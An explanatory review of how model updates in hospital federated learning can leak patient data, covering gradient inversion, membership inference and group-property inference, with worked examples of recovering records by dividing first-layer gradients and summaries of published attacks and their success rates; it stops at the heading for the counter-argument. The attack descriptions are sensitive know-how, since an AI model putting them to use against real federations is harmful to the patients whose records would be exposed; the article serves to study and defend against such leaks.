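# Privacy leakage from model updates in cross-silo federated learning, and the accuracy cost of noise-based defences in clinical settings

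## What hospitals exchange when they train a model together

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with several owners. Each owner trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server, which combines the updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for training on mobile phones. In medicine the owners are usually hospitals, and researchers call this form, in which a few organisations take part, cross-silo federated learning. An update contains no patient records, but it is computed from them, and under some conditions a recipient can use it to recover information about the patients. Hospitals can add random noise to their updates to prevent this, but the noise also makes the shared model less accurate,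 which in a clinical model means missed diagnoses and false alarms.

Hospitals use federated learning because one hospital often has too few patients to train a good model, and the law or a contract often forbids pooling records. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*, reviewed 160 studies with 8,149 comparisons. Decentralized models, which are trained across sites without pooling records, were more accurate than single-site models in 83% of comparisons. Models trained on pooled data were more accurate than decentralized ones in 78% of comparisons, but where both were good enough for clinical use, the median gap was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Adding noise to protect privacy reduces the accuracy gained by training together.

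Hospitals still train models together on a fairly small scale. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) lists working systems that include a network of nine Québec hospitals with more than a million patients and a German network that reaches all 38 university clinics. Six of the German clinics have trained a model together. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on such projects and found that adoption was limited. Interviewees consistently named legal privacy requirements as a major obstacle.

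### Parameters, loss, gradient and batch

A model might estimate a patient's chance of returning to hospital within 30 days from two inputs, the patient's age (in decades above 50) and the number of earlier admissions. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total $z$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The two weights and the constant are the model's parameters. An image model can have millions of parameters, but training works the same way.

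The loss measures how wrong a prediction turned out to be. Here it is $-\ln p$ for a patient who did return and $-\ln(1-p)$ for one who did not. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Training moves each parameter a small step the opposite way. For this model, one patient's gradient is

$$(p - y) \times (\text{age},\ \text{admissions},\ 1),$$

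where $y$ is 1 if the patient returned and 0 otherwise.

If all three parameters start at zero, $p$ is 0.5 for every patient. For a 70-year-old with three earlier admissions who did return, the gradient is $(0.5 - 1) \times (2, 3, 1) = (-1, -1.5, -0.5)$. Subtracting one tenth of this gradient from the parameters changes them to $(0.1, 0.15, 0.05)$ and raises the estimate for this patient from 0.50 to 0.67.

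Training software usually averages the gradients of a group of records, called a batch. A second patient, aged 60 with no earlier admissions, stayed out of hospital and has the gradient $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. The average for the batch of two is $(-0.25, -0.75, 0)$.

Anyone who received the first patient's gradient alone could divide its first two entries by the third to get the patient's exact age and admissions, 2 and 3. This doesn't work for the batch of two, because the third entry is zero. Much of the dispute is about whether a better method can still separate the patients in a batch.

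### One training round

Imagine five hospitals that train a model to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays, with one X-ray per patient.

| Hospital | Patients | With tuberculosis | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, university hospital | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.500 |
| B, city hospital | 5,000 | 300 | 0.250 |
| C, city hospital | 3,000 | 180 | 0.150 |
| D, regional hospital | 1,500 | 60 | 0.075 |
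| E, rural hospital | 500 | 10 | 0.025 |

McMahan and colleagues describe two ways to run a round. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), the server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to all five hospitals. Each hospital $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ on a batch of its own records and sends it back. In the original version the batch is everything the hospital has, though a hospital can also draw a smaller one. The server then averages the gradients and takes one step:

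$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of records at hospital $k$, $n$ is the total, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Hospital A's gradient has a weight of one half in the average, and hospital E's has a weight of one fortieth.

FedAvg (federated averaging) starts with the same broadcast, but each hospital then carries on alone for a while. It splits its records into batches of size $B$, takes a step after each batch, and goes through all its records $E$ times. That makes $E n_k / B$ steps. Then it sends its parameters, $w^k_{t+1}$, and the server averages those:

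$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

The attraction is less traffic. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with FedSGD.

If a hospital takes only one local step, sending parameters instead of a gradient does not hide the gradient. The hospital sends $w_t - \eta g_k$, and anyone who knows $w_t$ and $\eta$ can subtract this from $w_t$ and divide by $\eta$ to get $g_k$. With more local steps, the update combines several gradients. With batches of 50 and two passes over its data, hospital A takes 400 steps, so its update is the sum of 400 gradients, each computed from a different batch and a slightly different model. Under the same settings, hospital E, the smallest, takes only 20 steps, so its update combines the fewest gradients.

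### Few participants, all of them known

Much of the early research on federated learning focused on phones, and its conclusions do not always apply to hospitals. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, put a cross-silo federation at 2 to 100 participants and a cross-device one at up to ten billion. A phone will probably take part in a given training task only once, and the server has no persistent identifier for it. At least one phone in twenty drops out mid-round. The server can identify each hospital from one round to the next, and hospitals are nearly always online and can take part in every round.

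This simplifies training but weakens privacy, because the server receives updates computed from the same patients round after round and knows which hospital sent each one. A patient of hospital E is also hidden among far fewer people than a phone user is.

Hospitals' data also differ in several ways that Avent and colleagues distinguish. Scanners and patient populations vary, so the images look different. The share of sick patients varies, from 10% at hospital A to 2% at hospital E. Two radiologists may label the same shadow differently. Some hospitals have far more records than others. These differences make a shared model harder to train even before anyone adds noise.

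### Who sees what

Garcia-Dias and colleagues ran a platform called FLIP between a British and a Thai site. Hospitals on FLIP share only model updates, counts of matching patients, performance figures for each round, and logs. Images and individual records stay at the hospital. Each site decides whether to take part in each project.

Whoever runs the server receives every hospital's update in every round and knows the model the hospitals started from. Security researchers usually assume one of two kinds of server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol, but its operator tries to learn about patients from the updates. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (2026) tests an attack of this kind, in which the operator tries to rebuild MRI scans from gradients. With an active server, the operator also alters the model or the training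 procedure so that the updates reveal more. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) assumes an active server and treats it as a worst case, but a plausible one for international consortia with uneven oversight. Little can be inferred about one kind of server from results for the other, so any description of an attack should state which kind it assumes.

Each hospital receives the combined model every round. A hospital that knows how the updates are weighted can subtract its own contribution, which leaves the weighted sum of the other hospitals' updates. That sum mixes four updates when five hospitals take part, but contains only the partner's update when there are two.

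The server in a federation can be run by one of the participating hospitals rather than a neutral party. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), two centres, in Heidelberg and Utrecht, trained a model that outlines children's organs before radiotherapy. Utrecht both hosted the server and took part in the training, so it received Heidelberg's parameters. Because firewalls blocked a direct link, the parameters also passed through a cloud storage service every round.

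The last potential attacker is whoever receives the finished model, who may hold all its parameters or only be able to submit cases and read the predictions. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The UK-US blog series on privacy-preserving federated learning* (2023), a British government publication, separates attacks on updates from attacks on the trained model, which can work whether or not the training was federated. In many cross-silo projects only the participants receive the model, as Avent and colleagues point out, so outsiders are a smaller worry there than the server and the partners.

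### Three kinds of leak

Reconstruction means recovering training records from an update. Researchers call it gradient inversion when the attacker starts from a gradient. An attacker who rebuilt a chest X-ray from hospital E's update might match it to another image of the same patient, for instance from an insurance file, and learn that this person has tuberculosis. A rebuilt radiology report could be worse, since the diagnosis is written out.

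In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record, or something close to it, tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The harm depends on who else is in the data. In the tuberculosis federation most patients are healthy, so membership mainly reveals that someone had an X-ray at one of these hospitals. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence* (2026) discusses the same attack for brain-tumour scans. If every scan in a training set comes from a tumour patient, correctly inferring that a person's scan is in the set reveals that they have a tumour.

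An attacker who infers group properties learns something about a hospital's patients as a whole, such as the share with drug-resistant tuberculosis or the share of recent migrants, rather than about any single patient. An insurer could use this to raise prices for a district, and a neighbourhood could get a bad reputation. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (2026), a survey, cites earlier experiments in which joint training exposed traits such as gender or location. Other papers divide the threats into narrower categories. For example, *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* (2026) treats inferring disease labels and tracing data to an institution as separate threats.

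### Measuring accuracy and resemblance

Most clinical studies of noise report the harm to a model as a drop in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the AUC as the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. The paper gives the example of a model for ovarian cancer with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, although even women at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Noise could in principle damage a model's probabilities without changing its AUC.

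Other measures need a threshold above which the model flags a patient. Suppose the tuberculosis model flags 20 of hospital E's 500 patients, and 8 of them are among the 10 who have the disease. Precision, the share of flagged patients who are sick, is 8/20 = 0.40. Recall, the share of sick patients whom the model flags, is 8/10 = 0.80. F1 combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

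here 0.53. Plain accuracy is 97.2%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a model flagging nobody would reach 98%. For rare diseases, accuracy figures deserve suspicion.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A useless model scores roughly the share of patients who are sick, which is about 0.10 at hospital A and 0.02 at hospital E, so the same AUPRC means different things at the two hospitals. Studies of noise-based defences report both AUPRC and F1, although Van Calster and colleagues advise against using either in medicine, partly because neither gives direct credit for correctly identifying healthy patients.

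Attack studies need a different sort of measure, one for how closely a rebuilt image resembles the original. Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality*, set out the two most common. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where MAX is the brightest possible value and MSE the average squared difference between the images' pixels. On a scale of 0 to 255, a typical error of 25 grey levels gives about 20 decibels and one of 8 levels about 30. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch and averages the results. It runs from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1.

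Neither PSNR nor SSIM measures privacy. Breger and colleagues damaged an MRI scan in five ways, including changing its brightness and cutting a hole in it, and PSNR was the same for all five. SSIM did not properly reflect the hole. A brightened scan is still fully recognisable, so a mediocre PSNR does not show that a patient's privacy is safe. PSNR can also overstate a leak. *Beyond Gradients* (2022) includes a rebuilt face with a PSNR of 21, in line with successful reconstructions elsewhere, that lacks the features needed to identify the person. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023), people judged whether rebuilt images gave away the originals, and PSNR and similar scores matched their judgements only weakly. A claim that an attack succeeded, or that noise stopped it, is therefore stronger when someone has looked at the images.

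### Four positions

European regulators have left the matter open. The AEPD's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing from the Spanish data protection authority and its EU counterpart, cautions against treating updates as anonymous, yet adds that in most cases it may be impossible to reconstruct the training data from them. Researchers divide along similar lines, and again over what to do about it:

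- Updates expose patients, because attackers can recover records, or facts about them, from what hospitals send.
- Realistic training resists reconstruction, because the successful attacks rely on conditions that working federations seldom meet.
- Hospitals should add enough noise for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output, and accept the loss of accuracy.
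- Hospitals do better with less noise than a strong guarantee requires, or with other protections such as secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

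## The case that an update exposes patients

People who believe that updates expose patients point out that a hospital computes its update by putting its records through a formula the server knows, using a model the server sent. The server lacks only the records, and the update contains a great deal of information about them. A batch of 50 patients with 20 measurements each amounts to 1,000 unknown numbers. If a neural network has 1,000 units in its first layer, that layer alone returns 21,000 gradient entries, all of which depend on those 1,000 numbers. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee that anyone can solve them, since many may repeat the same information, but researchers have found several ways to solve them since 2019.

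### Recovering a record by division

For the readmission model, anyone who held one patient's gradient could recover the patient's age and admissions by dividing two of its entries by the third. The same division works on a neural network of any depth if its first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron in that layer receives every input value.

Neuron $j$ multiplies the record $x$ by its weights $w_j$ and adds a constant $b_j$, called the bias:

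$$z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$$

It passes $z_j$ on to the next layer if $z_j$ is positive and passes on zero otherwise. This rule is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and a neuron with a positive $z_j$ is said to fire. Let $c_j$ be the rate at which the loss $\ell$ rises as $z_j$ rises. The weights and the bias affect the loss only through $z_j$. Raising the bias by a small amount raises $z_j$ by the same amount, and raising a weight raises $z_j$ by that amount times the input value. So for one patient,

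$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = c_j\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = c_j, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell / \partial w_j}{\partial \ell / \partial b_j} = x.$$

The value of $c_j$ depends on every later layer and on the patient's diagnosis. The attacker doesn't need to know it, because it cancels.

Suppose a model predicts death from sepsis using age divided by 100 and blood lactate divided by 10. A 67-year-old with a lactate of 4.0 has the inputs 0.67 and 0.40. If $c$ is −0.3 at some neuron, the hospital sends $-0.3 \times 0.67 = -0.201$ and $-0.3 \times 0.40 = -0.120$ for the two weights, and −0.3 for the bias. Dividing the first two numbers by the third recovers the inputs. A neuron that doesn't fire has $c = 0$ and reveals nothing about them, but a layer usually has hundreds of neurons, and one that fires is enough to recover both inputs.

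With two patients in the batch, their contributions add up. Suppose the second patient is 35, has a lactate of 8.0, and has $c = -0.1$ at the same neuron. (The batch average also divides everything by two, which cancels in the ratio.)

| | Age weight | Lactate weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | −0.201 | −0.120 | −0.3 |
| Second patient | −0.035 | −0.080 | −0.1 |
| What the server sees | −0.236 | −0.200 | −0.4 |

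The server's division now gives 0.59 and 0.50, or a 59-year-old with a lactate of 5.0. This matches neither patient, because the result is an average that weights the first patient three times as heavily as the second. If the second patient's $c$ were +0.1 instead, which can happen when one patient died and the other survived, the division would give an 83-year-old with a lactate of 2.0, and both values would lie outside the range between the two real patients.

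### Subtracting one patient to expose the next

An attacker can separate the patients because different neurons fire for different patients. Suppose another neuron fires for the second patient only, so its ratio is exactly that patient's record, (0.35, 0.80). The attacker runs this record through a copy of the model, works out that it added −0.035, −0.080 and −0.1 to the first neuron's gradients, and subtracts these from the bottom row of the table. This leaves −0.201, −0.120 and −0.3, the first patient's contribution alone.

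Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, turned this into an attack on whole batches:

1. The attacker does the division for every neuron, which gives one candidate record per neuron.
2. Some candidates are real patients and others are blends. The attacker puts each candidate through the model with every possible diagnosis and compares the resulting bias gradients with the observed ones. A real record with the right diagnosis fits exactly. A blend fits with no diagnosis at all.
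3. The attacker subtracts the contributions of all confirmed records and starts again, stopping when a pass finds nobody new.

The second step matters because subtracting a blend of records would introduce errors into every later pass. From this step, the attacker also learns each patient's diagnosis and which recovered records are genuine.

Earlier attacks of this kind stopped after the first pass, and geometry limited how many records they could recover. A neuron's weights and bias define a flat boundary through the space of possible records, and the neuron activates only for patients on one side of it. A boundary can separate a patient with extreme values from everyone else, but not a patient whose values lie in the middle of the group. Subtracting the records already recovered removes this limit, because patients closer to the middle then become the outermost ones left and can be separated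 in turn.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested an honest-but-curious server on eight public datasets. For five of them, the table gives the share of a batch that the server recovered exactly.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
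| HARUS (tables of smartphone motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The main result, recovery of 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128, holds for only two of the image datasets, and recovery collapses on every dataset by a batch size of 256. Still, the server in these tests changed nothing and only read what it received. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi report that the best earlier passive attack recovered about 65 records with a network of the same width.

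The attack works only if the hospital sends the gradient of a single batch, as in FedSGD, and the model's first layer is fully connected with ReLU. The tests used a freshly initialised two-layer network, so they correspond only to the first round of training. Extending the attack to FedAvg is future work. Models for tables of patient data often begin with a fully connected layer, but models for images usually begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the picture. For these models, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, proposed an attack that uses the division to recover the input of the first fully connected layer, wherever it sits, and then works backwards through the convolutional layers to the image.

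In one batch of 256 images, the cascade recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive passes, then stalled at a total of 61. The images recovered early were darker and less typical than the rest. If the same is true of clinical data, the patients most exposed are those with rare conditions or extreme laboratory values, who are also the easiest to recognise.

An active server can extract more from an update by choosing the first layer's parameters so that only a few patients activate each neuron. With this kind of tampering, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered over 90% of the records in batches of several hundred on many of their datasets, including every record in a HARUS batch of 512.

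### Searching for an image that fits the gradient

Gradient matching is slower and less exact than division, but it needs no special first layer. The attacker guesses the records and improves the guess until it would have produced the observed gradient. *DualMask*, a paper on defences, writes the goal in roughly this form:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \nabla \ell(x, y) - g \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

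Here $g$ is the gradient the hospital sent, $\nabla \ell(x,y)$ is the gradient that a guessed image $x$ with label $y$ would produce, $R$ is a penalty on implausible images, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that penalty.

The attacker starts the search from an image of random pixels, computes the image's gradient on the shared model, and measures how far that gradient is from $g$. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap, and repeats these steps, often thousands of times. Only the image changes during this process, whereas in ordinary training a hospital adjusts the model and its records stay fixed.

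Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). According to Eltaras and colleagues, it rebuilt small images accurately, pixel by pixel, from batches of up to eight, but mostly on simple networks. In 2020 Geiping and colleagues changed the method to compare only the directions of the two gradients, and added a penalty called total variation. These changes let the attack recover small images from batches of up to a hundred.

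Total variation adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 100, 102, 103 and 105 scores 5, while a row with 100, 30, 180 and 60 scores 340. Many images match a gradient fairly well, and most of them look like static. Neighbouring pixels in a real X-ray usually have similar brightness, so penalising total variation steers the search away from static and towards a plausible X-ray.

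The 2019 method does poorly on hospital scans when used on its own. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, 30,000 search steps on single MRI slices recovered only coarse anatomy, with a PSNR of at most 11 decibels and an SSIM of at most 0.16. Smoothness is a weak description of what a scan looks like, and later attacks use a much better one.

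### Using a model that knows what scans look like

At the medical imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, Wang, Gan and colleagues presented *GradInvDiff*, an attack that uses a diffusion model. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise from real images. Once trained, it can turn pure noise into a new, realistic image step by step. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on public medical images, which any attacker could download. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server that infers the labels from the gradient.

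At each cleaning step the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner image, $\mu$. The attacker takes five gradient-matching steps from there to reach an adjusted image, $\mu^*$, and continues from a blend of the two:

$$\gamma_t\, \mu^* + (1 - \gamma_t)\, \mu$$

The share $\gamma_t$ falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the hospital's gradient sets the outlines early and the diffusion model fills in the fine detail towards the end. Diffusion models also add a little fresh noise at each step. The attack keeps only the part of that noise that lies along the line between $\mu$ and $\mu^*$, so that it doesn't undo the matching.

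Wang and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, the small LeNet and the deeper ResNet18. They used chest X-rays at 224 by 224 pixels, and liver CT slices and blood-cell images at 64 by 64. Each cell below gives PSNR in decibels, then SSIM, apparently for one image per batch.

| Images and network | Zhu's method | Geiping's method | GradInvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, LeNet | 8.7 / 0.01 | 20.2 / 0.78 | 21.3 / 0.72 |
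| Chest X-ray, ResNet18 | 8.6 / 0.02 | 15.7 / 0.26 | 16.4 / 0.47 |
| Liver CT, LeNet | 10.3 / 0.10 | 18.7 / 0.46 | 23.6 / 0.82 |
| Liver CT, ResNet18 | 9.3 / 0.08 | 14.2 / 0.38 | 20.7 / 0.71 |
| Blood cells, LeNet | 11.5 / 0.06 | 18.9 / 0.63 | 20.7 / 0.63 |
| Blood cells, ResNet18 | 8.8 / 0.19 | 11.5 / 0.45 | 17.8 / 0.58 |

The diffusion model helps most with liver scans and with the deeper network. It helps less on chest X-rays with LeNet, where Geiping's method has the higher SSIM. Wang and colleagues put more weight on a third measure, LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how similar two images look. Lower scores mean greater similarity. On those X-rays, GradInvDiff scores 0.16 and Geiping's method scores 0.58.

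Larger batches made the reconstructed images worse. With eight blood-cell images in a batch, the PSNR fell from 20.7 to 16.7 decibels on LeNet and from 17.8 to 12.9 on ResNet18. The ResNet18 result isn't much better than the 11.5 decibels that Geiping's method reached on the same network, though Wang and colleagues call the quality stable. They didn't test larger batches on X-rays or CT.

A generator trained on thousands of chest X-rays will produce a convincing one whatever the gradient contains, so a shadow on the lung in a rebuilt image might come from the patient's scan or from the generator. The scores avoid this problem by comparing each rebuilt image with the original, which an attacker can't do. Even so, the liver results are hard to explain as generic anatomy. An attack with the same kind of generator but a cruder use of the gradient scored only 15.1 decibels on ResNet18, against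 20.7, so the gradient contained more of the patient's own scan than earlier attacks had extracted.

*Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* cites evidence that attackers can sometimes rebuild retinal images from gradients too.

### Tables of patient data

Much of the data hospitals want to train on is tabular, such as ages, laboratory values and diagnosis codes. For some years, tables seemed safer than images. Attacks that reconstruct an image by adjusting pixel values in small steps work badly on categories such as blood group, which have no intermediate values. An attacker can also recognise a reconstructed face, but can't tell by looking whether a reconstructed patient record is correct, because a 59-year-old with a lactate of 5.0 is as plausible as a 67-year-old with a lactate of 4.0.

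Dimitrov, Vechev and colleagues (2022), in *TabLeak*, dealt with both difficulties. Their attack represents each categorical value as a set of probabilities, which it can adjust smoothly during the search. It repeats the search many times and treats the entries on which the runs agree as reliable. The attack extracted large subsets of the private data with over 90% accuracy from batches of 128, and was tested on both FedAvg and FedSGD. Agreement between runs is only a rule of thumb for judging whether an entry is correct, though. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, point out that TabLeak needs ten to thirty repetitions, accepts only the most consistent quarter of the entries, and still returns noisy records with gaps.

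Diana and colleagues designed an attack that lets the server prove its results are correct. They assume an active server, which may choose the model's parameters but not add layers. In outline, the server sets the first layer so that its neurons cut the space of possible records into parallel slices. The difference between neighbouring neurons then depends only on the patients in one slice. An algebraic test shows when a slice contains a single patient, whose record the server can recover exactly. The server divides the remaining slices more finely in the next round.

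The target was a client that sent gradients computed on all 2,048 of its records at once. The server recovered every record within 11 rounds and produced no false ones. An older attack of the same family found nearly 1,000 real records after four rounds, but also produced about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't tell from the real ones.

These records came from an American income survey, and the other tests used house sales, smartphone motion data and small photographs, so nobody has shown this on patient data. But the method doesn't depend on what the columns represent, and cross-silo training suits it because hospitals stay for all 11 rounds and a small hospital's whole dataset may well be under 2,048 records. The method works only if the hospitals accept the server's parameters without checking them.

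### Clinical text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers per token. In many models only the rows for tokens that occur in the training text get a non-zero gradient. If the row for "metastasis" is non-zero, somebody's notes contain the word. Melis, Song and colleagues described this leak in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2019). It requires no search at all, and it works however large the batch is. (Some models use the same table for input and output, which blurs the pattern.)

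Reconstructing sentences is harder than recovering the words in them. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Deng and colleagues applied gradient matching to text in 2021 and recovered up to half of the tokens on average, but word order remained one of the main obstacles.

*DAGER* (2024) introduced an exact method that an honest-but-curious server can use to recover text from gradients. The gradient of the model's first attention layer is built from the vectors representing the batch's tokens. If the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has numbers, combinations of these vectors fill only part of the available space, and the attacker can test whether each token in the vocabulary lies in that part. The same test then confirms whole sequences. DAGER recovered complete batches of up to 128 sequences almost perfectly. It stops working when the number of tokens in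 the batch reaches the vector length. In some small models that limit is 768 tokens, roughly a page of text.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets past DAGER's token limit. The attacker is another participant rather than the server. It receives the combined model like everyone else and subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the average gradient of its partners. From this the attacker works out which tokens occurred, uses the language model to propose likely sentences, checks each one against the gradient, and subtracts those it confirms. The cascade for images uses the same idea. In one test with four clients and 128 short sentences, the first pass found 51 sentences and seven more passes found another 49. With up to four times as many tokens as DAGER's limit allows, the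 attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences word for word.

For hospitals, this means an honest server may not be enough to protect patients if a partner tries to recover their data. Recovery also didn't change across 20 FedAvg settings that varied the number of local steps and the learning rate. But the attack works fully only on one family of language models, and recovery dropped sharply when the sentences reached 96 tokens. The medical test text came from published biomedical articles, which are tidier than a doctor's notes.

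*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* uses clinical text consisting of discharge summaries, diagnostic reports and chest X-ray reports, with identifying details removed. The researchers divided this text among six simulated hospitals. The attack uses an active server, which inserts a small extra module near the start of the model. This module allows the division from the first-layer derivation to work separately for most tokens. The attack recovered between 31% and 44% of sentences exactly, and larger batches gave little protection. With one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the share recovered from discharge summaries fell from 42% at a batch size of 64 to 37% at 256. One reconstructed discharge letter was missing only about ten words and still included the greeting with the patient's stand-in name and the mention of a hernia operation.

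A lot of clinical text is boilerplate, so counting the exact sentences recovered may overstate what an attacker learns about any patient. The study therefore also counted medical terms, such as diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The attack recovered 18% of a reference list of 1,440 terms with a tokenizer made for radiology, and 9% to 13% with two general ones. The radiology tokenizer tends to keep medical terms whole, which makes them easier to recover, while the general ones split them into fragments. Choosing a tokenizer that improves a clinical model can therefore also make the model leak more.

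The study calls its figures an upper bound. The simulated hospitals used no defences, and the inserted module added about 1.4% to the model's parameters, an increase that a routine check of the model's size would catch.

A failed attack is weak evidence that an update is safe. *TIGER* (2026), another attack on language models, notes that many existing methods depend on computationally intensive searches, or on filters that small numerical errors can disrupt. Such methods may fail even when the patient's text is still in the gradient.

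### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference requires much less information from an update than reconstruction does, since the attacker already has the person's scan or record and only needs to learn whether the hospital trained on it. A hospital's update is the sum of the changes that its training records caused. If a scan was one of those records, the update should point slightly more in the direction of the change that the scan would cause by itself. In a model with millions of parameters, two unrelated directions rarely align by chance, so even slight alignment can be detectable.

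In 2019 Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr found that federated models are at least as vulnerable to membership inference as models trained in one place, and that the updates give an attacker additional information. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* tests a newer attack, FedMIA, on a model that converts brain MRI into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. For each candidate scan, the server computes the gradient on the current shared model and measures the angle between it and each hospital's update. Brain scans all produce broadly similar gradients, so a small angle alone is weak evidence that a hospital trained on the scan. The server uses the other hospitals' updates to estimate the normal range of angles for a scan that a hospital didn't train on, and flags the scan if the target hospital's angle falls well outside that range.

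The attack distinguished training scans from other scans with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99, in the same system where gradient matching recovered only coarse anatomy. An update can therefore reveal whose scans went into it even when it is nearly useless for reconstructing them.

Two features of the study favour the attacker. The server already had the exact MRI and CT scans, and the four training hospitals had only 79 patients between them, which makes it easy for a model to memorise individuals. But small datasets are also why hospitals train together.

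The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public contest on the same question in 2025, using genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that did best against unprotected models. The server received models from four clients and had to identify which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. It could only submit records and read the predictions, but a colluding client revealed which records were its own. The attack combined seven simpler membership tests with the model's error on each record, and used the colluding client's records to learn how much weight to give each signal. It was right 53% of the time, compared with about 26% for random guessing.

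Some records were more exposed than the average indicates. On the colluding client's own model, where the training records were known, the attack identified all 13 of them while wrongly flagging at most 3% of the others. The records were soybean genomes, each with 125,767 gene variants, far more than the number of plants in the data. The clients also trained for 100 passes over their data, far more than usual in federated learning. De Carvalho Bertoli acknowledges that this encourages memorisation and favours the attacker. Human genetic studies of rare diseases can also have very many variants and few patients.

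Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, examined finished models and found the same unevenness on a much larger scale. For each of seven clinical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency records, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then tested, for each patient, whether a model's confidence revealed that the patient's data had been used to train it. The attack was hardly better than guessing on average, but it was almost always right for a small group of patients. This group grew with the size of the model. On a set of skin images, a small network left no patients that exposed, while a large one, which was also much better at diagnosis, exposed one in ten.

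Knolle and colleagues attacked the model itself rather than its updates, which they thought an attacker would seldom see in a careful deployment. Their result still applies to federated learning, because the server and every partner hospital hold the shared model. Each of them could run this attack, and federated training does nothing to stop it. The result also means that a low average score in any membership study, including one on updates, doesn't show that any individual patient is safe. The risk is most serious where membership reveals a diagnosis, as it would for a model Knolle and colleagues mention that uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work.

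Attackers can also use updates to infer properties of a whole group of patients. The server takes its own records, some from people with a certain trait and some from people without it, and computes the updates that each kind would produce on the current model. It trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart and applies it to a hospital's update. Because a hospital takes part in every round under its own name, the server can combine its guesses across training. Melis and colleagues' 2019 paper covered this attack too. For hospitals, there is less evidence for this attack than for membership inference. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* lists the inference of patients' demographics among the threats to eye clinics, but listing it does not show how often the attack would succeed.

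## The case that realistic training resists reconstruction

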